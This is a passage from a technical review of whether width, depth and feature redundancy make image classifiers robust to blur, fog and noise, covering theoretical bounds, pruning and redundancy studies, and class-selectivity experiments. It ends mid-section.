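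ResNet-50 was more accurate than ResNet-18 on clean images. It also had higher robustness scores for defocus blur (72.3% vs. 66.0%) and brighter images (67.9% vs. 62.8%). For motion blur, darker images and changes in colour saturation, the two networks scored within about half a percentage point of each other. Motion blur was the hardest of these corruptions, with scores of 40.2% for ResNet-18 and 40.7% for ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues conclude that better performance on clean images does not necessarily bring better robustness.

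The comparison changes several things at once. ResNet-50 has 32 more layers, a different kind of block and more than twice as many weights, and its last convolutional layer outputs 2,048 channels, compared with 512 in ResNet-18. On ImageNet-C, the same two designs lost almost the same number of points. If four times as many final channels gave general protection against corruption, ResNet-50 should have a clear advantage on ImageNet-C and be more robust to motion blur in tissue images.

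## What theory predicts about width, depth and stability

Published networks of different widths usually differ in other ways too, so comparing them rarely isolates the effect of width. A proof can isolate it, but only for networks simple enough to analyse. Three theoretical results are relevant to whether size protects a classifier, and each uses a different definition of robustness.

### Sensitivity to small random changes

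Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, analysed how far a network's output moves when its input changes slightly in a random direction. They call their measure perturbation stability:

$$\mathscr{P}(f,\epsilon)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\hat{x},W}\big\|\nabla_x f(x;W)^{T}(x-\hat{x})\big\|_2.$$

Here *x* is a clean image, *x̂* is a random point within distance ε of *x*, and *W* denotes the network's weights. The gradient ∇ₓ*f* is the slope of the outputs with respect to the pixels. Despite the measure's name, a larger value means a less stable network.

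The network in the proof is fully connected, so every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. It has *L* layers, *m* units in each hidden layer, *d* inputs and *o* outputs. The main bound covers lazy training, in which the network fits its data while its weights hardly move from their random starting values. Up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{\mathscr{P}(f,\epsilon)}{\epsilon}\lesssim\Big(\sqrt{L^3m^2\beta_1^2\beta_L^2}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{m\,o\,\beta_1^2\beta_L^2}\Big)\gamma^{L-2}.$$

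The initial weights have standard deviation β₁ in the first layer, γ√(2/*m*) in the middle layers and β_L in the last.

In the proof, the first term in the brackets is an allowance for the sensitivity that training can add, and the second is the sensitivity of an untrained random network. With the usual starting weights, the allowance at first grows with the square root of the width *m*. It peaks when *m* is about *L*³/2, then shrinks towards zero as the exponential decay outweighs the square-root growth. In this account, extra units therefore help only by leaving training less room to make the network more sensitive, not by cancelling errors.

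### How starting weights and training change the result

ReLU, the usual nonlinear function, replaces negative values with zero, which removes about half of a signal's energy at each layer. He initialization compensates by drawing the starting weights with a variance of 2/*m*, which gives γ = 1. LeCun initialization uses a variance of 1/*m*, so γ is about 0.71 and any change in the input shrinks from layer to layer. NTK initialization also has γ = 1 and responds to depth much as He initialization does.

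The table gives the bound's value for 784-pixel images in ten classes, the format of the MNIST handwritten digits, with the unknown constant set to 1.

| Units per layer | He, 4 layers | He, 8 layers | LeCun, 4 layers | LeCun, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.09 | 4.41 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 128 | 0.55 | 7.23 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 512 | 0.12 | 6.84 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| 4,096 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

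With He initialization, the deeper network has a much higher bound unless both networks are very wide, in which case depth hardly affects it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that depth hurts robustness with He initialization and helps it exponentially with LeCun initialization. But in the table, the deeper LeCun network has the lower bound only at 4,096 units, and has the higher one at 128 and 512. The bounds are upper limits, so the true sensitivity could be far below them.

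A low perturbation stability value doesn't guarantee stable labels either. Halving all of a network's outputs halves the value but changes no label, because the highest score remains the highest. LeCun initialization shrinks the differences between class scores along with the effect of the disturbance, so part of its apparent advantage may only reflect smaller outputs. Zhu and colleagues point out that this loss of signal also makes deep networks hard to train.

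Their second bound covers non-lazy training, in which the weights move a long way from very small starting values. It applies to a network with two layers and one output, early in training, when the number of units *m* is much larger than the square of the number of training examples *n*. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of about 1/*m*ᶜ, with *c* at least 1.5, then

$$\frac{\mathscr{P}}{\epsilon}\lesssim\big(n+\sqrt{n\log m}\big)\Big(n^{-3/2}\,m^{1/2-c}+m^{3/2-2c}\Big).$$

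This bound, which again omits constant factors, falls steadily as width increases. But the proof derives it by adding up the sizes of the weights, and for images of length 1 the same sum also limits the size of the output. A very wide network at this stage therefore gives an output near zero for every image. It is insensitive to noise, but it hasn't yet learned to tell the classes apart.

#### Tests on trained networks

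Zhu and colleagues checked the bounds by training fully connected networks on MNIST, with 11 widths from 16 to 16,384 units and five depths from 2 to 10 layers. With He initialization, sensitivity at every depth rose and then fell as the networks became wider. Sensitivity increased with depth under He initialization and decreased under LeCun initialization. Two-layer networks in the non-lazy setting were much less sensitive than lazy ones, and their sensitivity fell with width without rising first.

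The theory predicts the shape of these curves better than it predicts where they peak. For two-layer networks, the formula puts the peak at a width of about four units. Every network tested was wider than that, so sensitivity should only have fallen as width increased, but it rose at first. Unknown constants could explain the mismatch. Depth made a larger difference in convolutional networks than in fully connected ones. ResNet-34 was again more sensitive than the shallower ResNet-18, but sensitivity rose and fell only slightly with width.

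These experiments measured sensitivity, not accuracy on corrupted images. Their results also don't match the WideResNet results under Gaussian noise, where extra layers clearly helped and extra width did little beyond a certain point. The networks in the proof lack the shortcut connections that carry signals past some layers in ResNets and WideResNets.

### Random features under a shift in the data

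A network can be sensitive to its input and still give the right answer, so error on changed data measures robustness more directly than sensitivity does. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, calculated this error exactly for a simple model. Covariate shift means the inputs change but the rule connecting them to their labels does not.

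The model turns an input *x* of *d* numbers into *N* features:

$$h=\phi(Wx/\sqrt{d}).$$

The weights *W* are random and fixed, and φ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Training fits only the last layer, a weighted sum of the features, with an optional penalty on large weights. The inputs are normally distributed with mean zero, and each label is a number, a linear function of the input plus noise. "Overparameterized" here means having more random features than training examples, *N* > *n*. The results hold in the limit where *N*, *n* and *d* grow in proportion, and simulations with 512 inputs matched them closely.

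Some shifts are harder than others. In ordinary linear regression without random features, the error on shifted data is

$$E=\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1}\cdot\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{r_i}{\lambda_i},$$

where σ² is the variance of the label noise, λᵢ is the variance of the training data in direction *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the variance of the test data in that direction. Suppose that a third of the directions have a variance of 2 in training and the others 0.5, which makes the average 1. If the test data have a variance of 1 in every direction, the total is unchanged, but the average of *r*ᵢ/λᵢ rises from 1 to 1.5. Error rises by half because the test data vary more in directions where the training data varied little and the regression learned its weights poorly.

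#### Why more features reduce the error

Tripuraneni and colleagues split the error into bias and variance. Bias is the error of the average prediction over many random draws of training data and features. Variance is how much individual predictions scatter around that average.

When *N* equals *n* and there is no penalty, the model has just enough features to fit every training label exactly, including the noise. This may require huge weights, which make its predictions depend heavily on the random draw of features. With more features, many sets of weights fit the data, and the method gives the smallest, so variance falls as *N* grows beyond *n*. Bias also falls or stays level if the training and test data have the same overall variance.

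The gap between error on shifted and unshifted data shrinks too. In the overparameterized range without a penalty, the two errors lie on a straight line as the number of features varies:

$$E_{\mathrm{shifted}}=E_0+s\,E_{\mathrm{clean}}.$$

The slope *s* is at least 1 for a hard shift. With a slope of 1.5 and *E*₀ = 0.1, a model with a clean error of 0.4 has a shifted error of 0.7, while a wider one with a clean error of 0.2 has a shifted error of 0.4. The gap between shifted and clean error falls from 0.3 to 0.2. Published ImageNet networks show a similar pattern, with a slope above 1 on greyscale images and below 1 on images whose labels people readily agreed on.

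The overparameterized models all lie on the straight line, so a wider model does exactly as well on shifted data as its clean error predicts. Its extra features lower the shifted error by improving the model generally, but they add no effective robustness.

The benefit can also depend on how one sets the penalty. When Tripuraneni and colleagues tuned it on unshifted data, adding features increased error under hard shifts over part of the range. Tuning on shifted data removed this increase, but that is not possible when the corruptions are unseen.

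It is unclear which real networks count as overparameterized in this sense. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights and a training set of about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, so it has far more weights than examples. But the theory describes models in which only the last layer is trained, and ResNet-50's last layer receives only 2,048 features, far fewer than the number of photographs. By that count ResNet-50 is underparameterized, so the results on variance and the straight line don't apply to it.

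### How large a stable classifier must be

A classifier's label changes only if a disturbance carries the image across a boundary between classes. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) measure stability by the average distance to that boundary:

$$S(f)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\inf\{\|x-z\|_2: f(z)\neq f(x)\}\big].$$

Class stability is the distance from an image *x* to the nearest input *z* with a different label, averaged over images. For each image, the distance is therefore measured in the most harmful direction.

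The main result concerns classifiers that fit their training data very closely. The lowest true error within the chosen class of models must be above zero, for example because some labels are wrong. If a classifier's training error is lower than this by at least ε, then with high probability

$$S(f)<\max\left\{\frac{3K}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{nd}},\;\sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\log\frac{6K}{\varepsilon}}\right\}.$$

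Here *p* is roughly the number of parameters, *n* the number of training examples and *d* the dimension of the data. *K* is a constant, and *c* describes how tightly smooth functions of the data cluster around their averages. This clustering, called isoperimetry, holds for normal distributions and for points spread evenly over a sphere.

When *d* is large, the first expression matters most. A classifier with about as many parameters as training examples can have a stability of at most about 1/√*d*, and raising that limit to a constant level takes about *nd* parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so *nd* is about 154 million. WideResNet-28-10 has roughly a quarter that many weights. This doesn't prove that the network is unstable, because the constants are unknown and *d* may be much smaller if natural images occupy only a small part of the space of possible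 pixel values. The formula also counts all parameters equally, so it doesn't favour width over depth.

The result sets an upper limit on stability that rises with network size, so size is necessary for high stability, but it doesn't show that a large network reaches the limit. For example, attaching a billion weights to a small, unstable network and multiplying their output by zero would meet the size requirement without changing how the network labels any image. Von Berg and colleagues leave open whether size is also sufficient under suitable training. They cite earlier work that proved size is sufficient for one kind of lazily trained regression model but found that it isn't for a random-feature model.

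They also prove a similar requirement for networks with continuous scores, using the average size of the score margin divided by the network's steepest slope. Multiplying every score by ten leaves this ratio unchanged, so it avoids the scaling problem in perturbation stability.

In their experiments, fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers had 128 to 2,048 units per layer, and convolutional networks had widths from 128 to 1,024. The researchers aimed for at least 99% accuracy on the training images and excluded the narrowest eight-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10, which fell short. Class stability generally rose with width and then levelled off. However, the wider networks also had more weights, and the fully connected ones classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The researchers estimated distances by searching for harmful changes, not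 by testing fog or blur. They state that their theory gives no explicit bound on error when the data distribution shifts.

Studies of adversarial attacks disagree about width. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found that wider networks made less stable predictions than narrower ones trained with the same settings. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Gupta, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that larger networks were harder to attack. Neither result settles the question for corruptions, which often change an image much more than an attack does and are not chosen to cause errors.

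### Assumptions that blur and fog break

The table sets the main assumptions of each result against a trained convolutional network that receives blurred or foggy photographs.

| Result | Assumption | Blur or fog in a trained convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | The change is so small that the slope at the clean image predicts its effect | Strong corruption moves the image far enough to switch many units on or off |
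| | The change has a random direction | The change follows the edges and surfaces of the scene |
| | Weights hardly move, or the network has two layers and is early in training | Training runs to the end and reshapes the filters in many layers |
| Tripuraneni and colleagues | Inputs are normally distributed, and only their variances and correlations change | Photographs are not normally distributed, and fog also changes average brightness |
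| | Features are random, and the label is a linear function of the input | The network learns its features, and classes depend on pixels in a nonlinear way |
| | The same rule gives the label of a clean or shifted input | The label comes from the original scene, including details that are no longer visible |
| von Berg and colleagues | Training and test images come from the same distribution | Training images are clean and test images are corrupted |
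| | Distance to the nearest boundary measures robustness | The image moves a long way in a direction that may not lead to the nearest boundary |

The theory makes a wrong prediction for blur because it calculates the label from the blurred input. Suppose that each spatial frequency is a separate direction in the data. Blur removes most of the variance at high frequencies, where natural images vary least, so it is an easy shift by Tripuraneni and colleagues' definition. If one rescales the blurred images to their original total variance and label noise is low, the theory predicts an error no higher than on clean images. Real networks do worse on blurred images. In the theory, the lost detail no longer affects the right answer, but a real photograph of a cat is still labelled "cat" after blurring, even if the network needed the fur to recognise it.

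Gaussian noise fits the theory better. It is strongest at high frequencies relative to the image, so the theory correctly treats it as a hard shift, and its direction is random, as in Zhu and colleagues' definition. Its size is still a problem for their bound. At a variance of 0.005, the middle level in the WideResNet tests, noise moves a CIFAR-10 image by about √(3,072 × 0.005) = 3.9. That is 14% of the length of a uniform grey image at half brightness, which is about 28. A slope measured at the clean image may be a poor guide over that distance.

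## Repeated features in wide networks, and when repetition cancels errors

Redundancy would help by cancelling errors, whereas extra width does not help this way in Zhu and colleagues' theory. If several channels carry the same signal with different errors, the errors partly cancel when the next layer adds the channels. For this to happen, wide networks must repeat their features, and corruption must disturb the repeats differently. Researchers have tested the first condition much more thoroughly than the second.

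### Random subsets of the last layer

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, looked for repetition in the last hidden layer, which feeds the class scores. In a convolutional network, each neuron in this layer is the average of one channel over all its positions. They kept a random subset of the neurons, set the rest to zero and measured accuracy without retraining. They drew 500 subsets of each size.

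In a WideResNet-28-8 with 512 such neurons, random subsets of about 100 still classified nearly all the CIFAR-10 training images correctly. The critical size was about 200 of 1,024 neurons for a wider network on CIFAR-100, and about 50 of 512 for a fully connected network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Doimo and colleagues call a subset above the critical size a clone. Dividing the width by the critical size gives about five clones in each CIFAR network and ten in the digit network. Doimo and colleagues also report smaller critical sizes for the CIFAR networks, 64 and 128, which would make eight clones in each.

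Above the critical size, the test error *E* of a subset of *w* neurons followed a simple rule:

$$E(w)-E_\infty\propto w^{-1/2}.$$

Here *E*∞ is the error of an ensemble of 20 networks of the greatest width. Quadrupling the number of neurons halves the error above *E*∞, just as quadrupling the number of independent measurements halves the typical error of their average. Doimo and colleagues therefore interpret the neurons as noisy repeats of the same features. The matching exponent is weak evidence by itself, because a classification error is not an average of measurements and other processes could produce the same curve.

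A second, more direct test used linear regression to predict the outputs of all the neurons from those of a subset. Above the critical size, the subset explained almost all the variation, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between neurons. This supports the idea that information is copied rather than divided among neurons, but each copy is spread over a group of about 100, so individual neurons need not have duplicates.

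Small groups are enough because the features of different images vary along few directions. The intrinsic dimension of the last layer, the number of coordinates needed to describe its outputs, was 12 for CIFAR-10 and 14 for CIFAR-100. According to Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, this low dimension leaves room for repetition in a layer with hundreds of neurons.

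#### When the copies fail to appear

A wide last layer does not guarantee clones. Those in the WideResNet-28-8 formed late in training. The whole network classified every training image correctly by epoch 160, but its clones did not do so until about epoch 180. When the team trained the same network without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, the errors of different neurons stayed correlated and no clones formed.

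The width of the earlier layers also affects whether the last layer becomes redundant. Widening only the last layer of a WideResNet-28-1 did not lower its test error or make that layer redundant. In a DenseNet whose last layer stayed at 128 channels, widening the earlier layers produced clones, and 16 random neurons were then enough to fit the training images.

Doimo and colleagues found no clones in ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with a quarter to four times the usual number of channels. The widest network had 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer and still misclassified about 8% of the training images. Even 4,096 of those neurons reconstructed the whole layer less accurately than the clones did in the CIFAR networks, and the correlations between the remaining errors did not fall during training. Yet the widest network classified 79.5% of clean test images correctly, compared with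 77.6% for the standard width. Extra width can therefore improve a network's accuracy without producing independent copies of its features.

This result casts doubt on Hendrycks and Dietterich's suggestion that redundancy stabilised the large models on ImageNet-C. Those models also classify ImageNet photographs, and their last layers are much narrower than 8,192 channels. They have different architectures, so the result doesn't rule out redundancy, but their size alone doesn't establish it. Doimo and colleagues call the ability to form independent copies "a fair proxy of model quality and robustness", but they tested only clean images, so the part about robustness is a conjecture.

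### Two kinds of dispensable unit

In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) asked why wide networks don't overfit, and found that many units in these networks are dispensable. They distinguish prunable units, whose removal hardly changes the network's answers, from redundant units, whose outputs are linear combinations of the outputs of other units in the same layer.

The two properties can occur separately. Suppose a narrow network has one last-layer unit with output *u* and computes a class score θ*u*. The table lists three two-unit networks that compute exactly the same score. The output *v* is unrelated to *u*, and *b* is a large number.

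| Outputs of the two units | Weights in the last layer | Is one unit redundant? | Is one unit prunable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*, *u* | θ, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| *u*, *v* | θ, 0 | No | Yes |
| *u*, *u* | (θ + *b*)/2, (θ − *b*)/2 | Yes | No |

With θ = 1 and *b* = 10, the weights in the last row are 5.5 and −4.5. Removing the second unit makes the score 5.5 times its original value, even though the first unit still carries all the information. Whether a copy protects the network depends on the weights the next layer gives it.

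Casper and colleagues measured prunability as the share of units they could set to zero at random before 20% of the predicted labels changed. They measured redundancy with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a layer's outputs vary most. If 30 directions account for 95% of the variation among 100 units, 70 of the units count as redundant.

They then varied width from a quarter to four times the standard size and calculated a gain *g*, the factor by which the number of prunable or redundant units grows when width doubles. A gain of 2 means that these units keep the same share of the network, as one would expect in an untrained network. In almost every experiment, *g* was above 2 for both prunable and redundant units. The exceptions were redundant units in Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, and prunable units in ResNet-56 networks trained on random labels.

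A gain above 2 means that the share of redundant units rises when the width doubles, but most of the added units may still be needed. Suppose 100 of 400 units are redundant and *g* is 2.5. Doubling the width gives 250 redundant units out of 800, so their share rises from 25% to 31%. The number of redundant units rises by 150, while the number of other units rises by 250.

In the ImageNet networks, the number of prunable units grew much faster than the network, while the number of redundant units grew roughly in proportion to it. The growth in prunable units doesn't necessarily mean more error cancellation. A unit can be prunable because it rarely responds or because later layers don't use its output, and such a unit can't correct the errors of other units.

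Repeated features also aren't necessarily useful. Networks that memorised randomly labelled images still developed redundant units at a gain above 2, although they had learned nothing that would help with new images.

Casper and colleagues found that weight decay, dropout (silencing random units during training) and altered training images had only modest effects on either kind of unit in AlexNet. This need not conflict with the finding that clones need weight decay, because the two teams measured different things. A unit counts as redundant if it is linearly dependent on others, whereas a clone must be able to replace the whole layer. The network with weights of 5.5 and −4.5 meets the first requirement but not the second. Casper and colleagues did not test corrupted inputs, so their results concern the loss of units, not damage to the image.

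### How redundancy depends on the task

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) reused networks trained on ImageNet to classify other sets of photographs. They kept the filters fixed, chose neurons at random from the last hidden layer and trained a new final layer on those alone. In a ResNet-50, where the last hidden layer has 2,048 neurons, a random 20% of them gave accuracy on CIFAR-10 within 5% of the full layer's. Different random choices gave very similar results.

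Their measure of redundancy is the share of neurons one can discard:

$$\mathrm{DR}=1-\frac{f}{n},$$

where *n* is the number of neurons in the layer and *f* is the smallest number that, on average, keeps a chosen share of the full layer's accuracy. The table gives this measure in per cent for networks that must keep 90% of that accuracy. Nanda and colleagues tried only a few subset sizes, so the figures are approximate.

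| Network | Neurons | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | 384 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90 | 50 | 20 | 90 |
| WideResNet-50 | 2,048 | 95 | 80 | 50 | 95 |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 95 | 80 | 80 | 95 |

Every network needs about 100 to 200 neurons for CIFAR-10, however many it has. ResNet-50 can lose 90% of its last hidden layer on that task, but only 20% when classifying 102 kinds of flower. Redundancy therefore depends on the labels, which may be why Doimo and colleagues found no clones on ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes. Nanda and colleagues retrained the final layer for each subset of neurons, which lets the remaining neurons make up for the missing ones.

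WideResNet-50 has more redundancy than ResNet-50 on all four tasks, although their last hidden layers are equally wide. The extra channels are in earlier layers, which fits the DenseNet result. The two networks also differ in ImageNet accuracy (77% and 80%), so width may not be the only cause. A more controlled test varied the width of ResNet-50's last hidden layer and retrained the network each time. Narrower layers had less redundancy, and a version with eight neurons in that layer needed over 90% of them to come close to its full accuracy.

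A network with more redundancy is not necessarily more robust to every corruption. Nanda and colleagues found that ResNet-50 had more redundancy after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training made a WideResNet more accurate on the noisy images in CIFAR-10-C but less accurate on the foggy ones. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different networks and Nanda and colleagues measured redundancy on clean photographs.

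Random removal is also a milder test than corruption. Removing 80% of a layer's channels doesn't change the outputs of the other 20%, whereas blur can change the outputs of all the channels at once.

### Measuring redundancy and vulnerability separately

Counting removable neurons mixes up two questions: how many channels reveal the label on their own, and how many the network can't do without. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, give each question its own measure. Both rely on mutual information *I*(**X**; *Y*), the number of bits that the channels **X** = (*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) reveal about the label *Y*. The degree of redundancy is

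$$\bar R=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_i;Y)}{I(\mathbf X;Y)},$$

and the degree of vulnerability is

$$\bar V=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_i;Y\mid \mathbf X_{-i})}{I(\mathbf X;Y)}.$$

The first adds up the information each channel provides alone, and the second adds up the information each channel provides once all the others, written **X**₋ᵢ, are known. The table covers four arrangements of three channels.

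| Arrangement | Redundancy | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Each channel equals the label | 3 | 0 |
| One channel equals the label, the others are unrelated to it | 1 | 1 |
| The label is 1 if an odd number of channels are 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Any two channels together reveal the label, but none does alone | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows why one measure isn't enough. No channel has a copy, so redundancy is zero, but the label stays the same if any one channel is lost. A search for matching channels would miss this protection.

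Gutknecht and colleagues tested the measures on small fully connected networks for handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of five neurons each. During training, vulnerability fell in every layer. Redundancy jumped in the first epoch and ended higher in the two deeper layers than in the first layer. The team then silenced one neuron at a time. This lowered test accuracy by an average of 2.8% to 16.9%, depending on the layer, and accuracy tended to fall further when the silenced neuron contributed more to vulnerability (a rank correlation of 0.72).

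Training with one random neuron of a layer silenced at each step cut that layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold. After this training, silencing a neuron lowered accuracy by less than 0.3%. Redundancy changed far less, so a network can become much better protected against lost neurons without having many more neurons that each encode the label.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. As expected, widening one autoencoder's narrowest layer from 12 to 20 neurons increased redundancy about the image and reduced vulnerability.

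Both measures are averages, so fragile and duplicated information can cancel out in the scores. A system scores 1 for both redundancy and vulnerability if two channels must be combined to recover one bit and two others each hold a copy of a second bit. A system in which one channel holds everything has the same scores. Low vulnerability also shows only that an ideal decoder could still recover the label. The later layers of a trained network have fixed weights and may not use the surviving copy, much as Mummadi and colleagues' network made poor use of the blurred signals in its channels.

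Gutknecht and colleagues studied noise only in an error-correcting code, which adds three bits to a four-bit message so that the receiver can correct a single error. Without noise, the receiver can rebuild any missing bit from the others, so vulnerability is zero. As the chance of each bit flipping increases, vulnerability rises to a peak and then settles near 1, because only the direct copy of the message bit still carries much information about it. Protection measured on clean signals can disappear under noise, even when the noise affects each bit independently. Fog does not affect pixels independently, and the team did not compute either measure on corrupted images.

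### How much averaging can cancel

The benefit of repetition depends on how far the errors of different channels agree, and a short calculation makes this precise. Suppose *k* channels carry the same signal and corruption adds an error *e*ᵢ to each. The errors average zero, each has variance *s*, and every pair has correlation *r*. If the next layer takes the mean of the channels, the variance of its error is

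$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_i\Big)=\frac{1}{k^2}\big[ks+k(k-1)rs\big]=s\Big(r+\frac{1-r}{k}\Big).$$

In the square brackets, *ks* comes from the channels' variances and *k*(*k* − 1)*rs* from the covariances between pairs of channels. As *k* grows, the fraction (1 − *r*)/*k* shrinks towards zero, but *r* remains. The table uses *s* = 1.

| Channels averaged | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
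|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Sixteen channels with independent errors remove about 94% of the variance. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they remove 47%, and doubling their number to 32 lowers the variance only from 0.53 to 0.52. Adding more channels with that correlation never reduces the variance below what two independent channels achieve. The clones described by Doimo and colleagues correspond to the column for *r* = 0, where the typical error, the square root of the variance, falls as 1/√*k*.

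The formula assumes equal weights. If the next layer instead applies Casper and colleagues' weights of 5.5 and −4.5 to two copies with independent errors, the variance is 5.5² + 4.5² = 50.5 times that of a single channel, whereas equal weights would give half the single-channel variance. Redundant channels can therefore make a network much more sensitive to noise than it would be without them.

It also assumes that the errors average to zero. A corruption that lowers every channel by the same amount lowers their mean by that amount too, whatever *k* is. Low contrast had this effect in the batch normalization example.

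### Why copies of a filter fail together

What follows for width is an inference from this formula, and none of the studies of repeated features tests it directly. Consider a first-layer filter with weights **w** that covers a patch of pixels **x**. If corruption adds **δ** to the patch, the result before the nonlinear function is

$$\mathbf w^{T}(\mathbf x+\boldsymbol\delta)=\mathbf w^{T}\mathbf x+\mathbf w^{T}\boldsymbol\delta.$$

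A second filter with the same weights sees the same damaged pixels and makes the same error, **w**ᵀ**δ**. The correlation is 1, so copying alone cannot remove any of it. For two different filters on the same patch, Gaussian noise that is independent from pixel to pixel gives errors with correlation

$$r=\frac{\mathbf w_1^{T}\mathbf w_2}{\|\mathbf w_1\|\,\|\mathbf w_2\|}.$$

This is the usual measure of how similar the two sets of weights are. Filters with nothing in common make uncorrelated errors, but combining them helps only if they also carry the same signal.

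That can happen because photographs are regular. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness in clean images. One filter reads the left pixel and another reads the right, so the two filters agree on every clean image. Noise disturbs the pixels independently, so averaging the filters' outputs halves the noise variance. Fog brightens both pixels by nearly the same amount, so averaging removes almost none of the error. Even under noise, the second filter isn't essential, because one larger filter could average both pixels by itself. Kim and colleagues explain the benefit of large filters this way.

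In deeper layers, channels with different weights can still fail together because they draw on the same damaged channels below. Yang and colleagues conclude in *Suppress and Diversify* that the prevalence of non-robust features determines how robust a network and its parts are. Doubling every channel would leave the proportion of non-robust features unchanged. Of the studies of repeated channels, only theirs tested copies on corrupted images. The altered copies could have failed differently from the originals, but the gain was too small to show that they did.

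The independent errors that Doimo and colleagues found are instead small deviations from the neurons' shared features on clean images. These deviations can be uncorrelated even if all the neurons depend on fur texture, and blur would then weaken every neuron's response. To test whether corruption causes correlated errors, one would record how much each channel changes between the clean and corrupted versions of many images, then calculate the correlations between channels separately for each corruption and each width.

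Without that measurement, the best available check combines results from two teams. Doimo and colleagues estimate about 100 neurons per clone, which implies that widening WideResNet-28-4 to WideResNet-28-8 doubles the number of clones on CIFAR-10 from roughly two and a half to five. In Strisciuglio and colleagues' tests, the same widening barely changed accuracy under medium Gaussian noise, as one would expect if the copies made largely the same errors. With their noise-suppressing first layer, it raised accuracy by about 4 points. Perhaps that layer removes much of the shared error and leaves more independent errors for the extra channels to average out. The two teams trained their networks separately, so this explanation remains a guess until someone measures the correlations.

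## Experiments that spread or concentrate information across channels

Researchers can also directly test whether spreading information helps, by changing how a network distributes it across channels and measuring accuracy on corrupted images. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) did this in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* by controlling class selectivity during training. They compared networks of the same architecture and width, so differences in depth or number of weights can't explain their results.

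### How training controls selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos average a channel's output over all positions in an image, then over all images of each class. If μ_max is the largest of these class averages and μ_rest is the average response to the other classes, the selectivity index is

$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\mathrm{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\mathrm{rest}}}.$$

A channel with an average output of 6 for cats and 2 for the other classes has an index of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a channel that responds equally to every class and 1 for a channel that responds to only one.

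A low index doesn't mean that a channel reveals little about the label. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and a channel is either on or off. If it is on only for cats, its index is 1 and it provides 0.47 bits of information about the class. If it is on for five of the ten classes, its index is only 0.38, but it provides a full bit. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge that the index measures information imperfectly. Its main advantage is that it is differentiable, so training can change it along with everything else. They minimise

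$$\mathrm{loss}=-\sum_c y_c\log\hat y_c-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, where *y*_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability the network gives to class *c*. The second term contains μ_SI, the network's average index, which is calculated by averaging within each layer and then across layers so that deep layers with many channels don't dominate. The average excludes the final layer because class scores have to be selective.

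The loss rewards selectivity when the coefficient α is positive and penalises it when α is negative, with a stronger effect the further α is from zero. At α = −2, for example, lowering the average index from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces the loss by 0.2.

Selective networks could be more robust to corrupted images, because a corruption has fewer places to do harm when a few channels hold most of the information about a class. Unselective networks could instead be more robust, because damage to any one channel should matter less when many share the information. Selectivity could also make no difference, because the penalty changes aspects of the channels that corruption doesn't affect.

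### Accuracy on corrupted images

Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes, and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. For each value of α, they trained 20 copies each of ResNet-18 and ResNet-20, and five of ResNet-50. They tested the Tiny ImageNet networks on Tiny ImageNet-C, which has 15 corruption types, and the CIFAR-10 networks on all 19 types in CIFAR-10-C.

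Lowering selectivity improved accuracy on corrupted images. ResNet-18 classified 13.5% of them correctly without the extra term and 17% at α = −2, the best setting. Rewarding selectivity made little difference up to α = 1 and lowered accuracy beyond that. The pattern was similar in the other two networks, though high selectivity reduced accuracy even more in ResNet-20.

The table shows how many corruption types networks handled better when their selectivity was lower. It includes results from a shorter workshop version, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), which also divides each network's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones.

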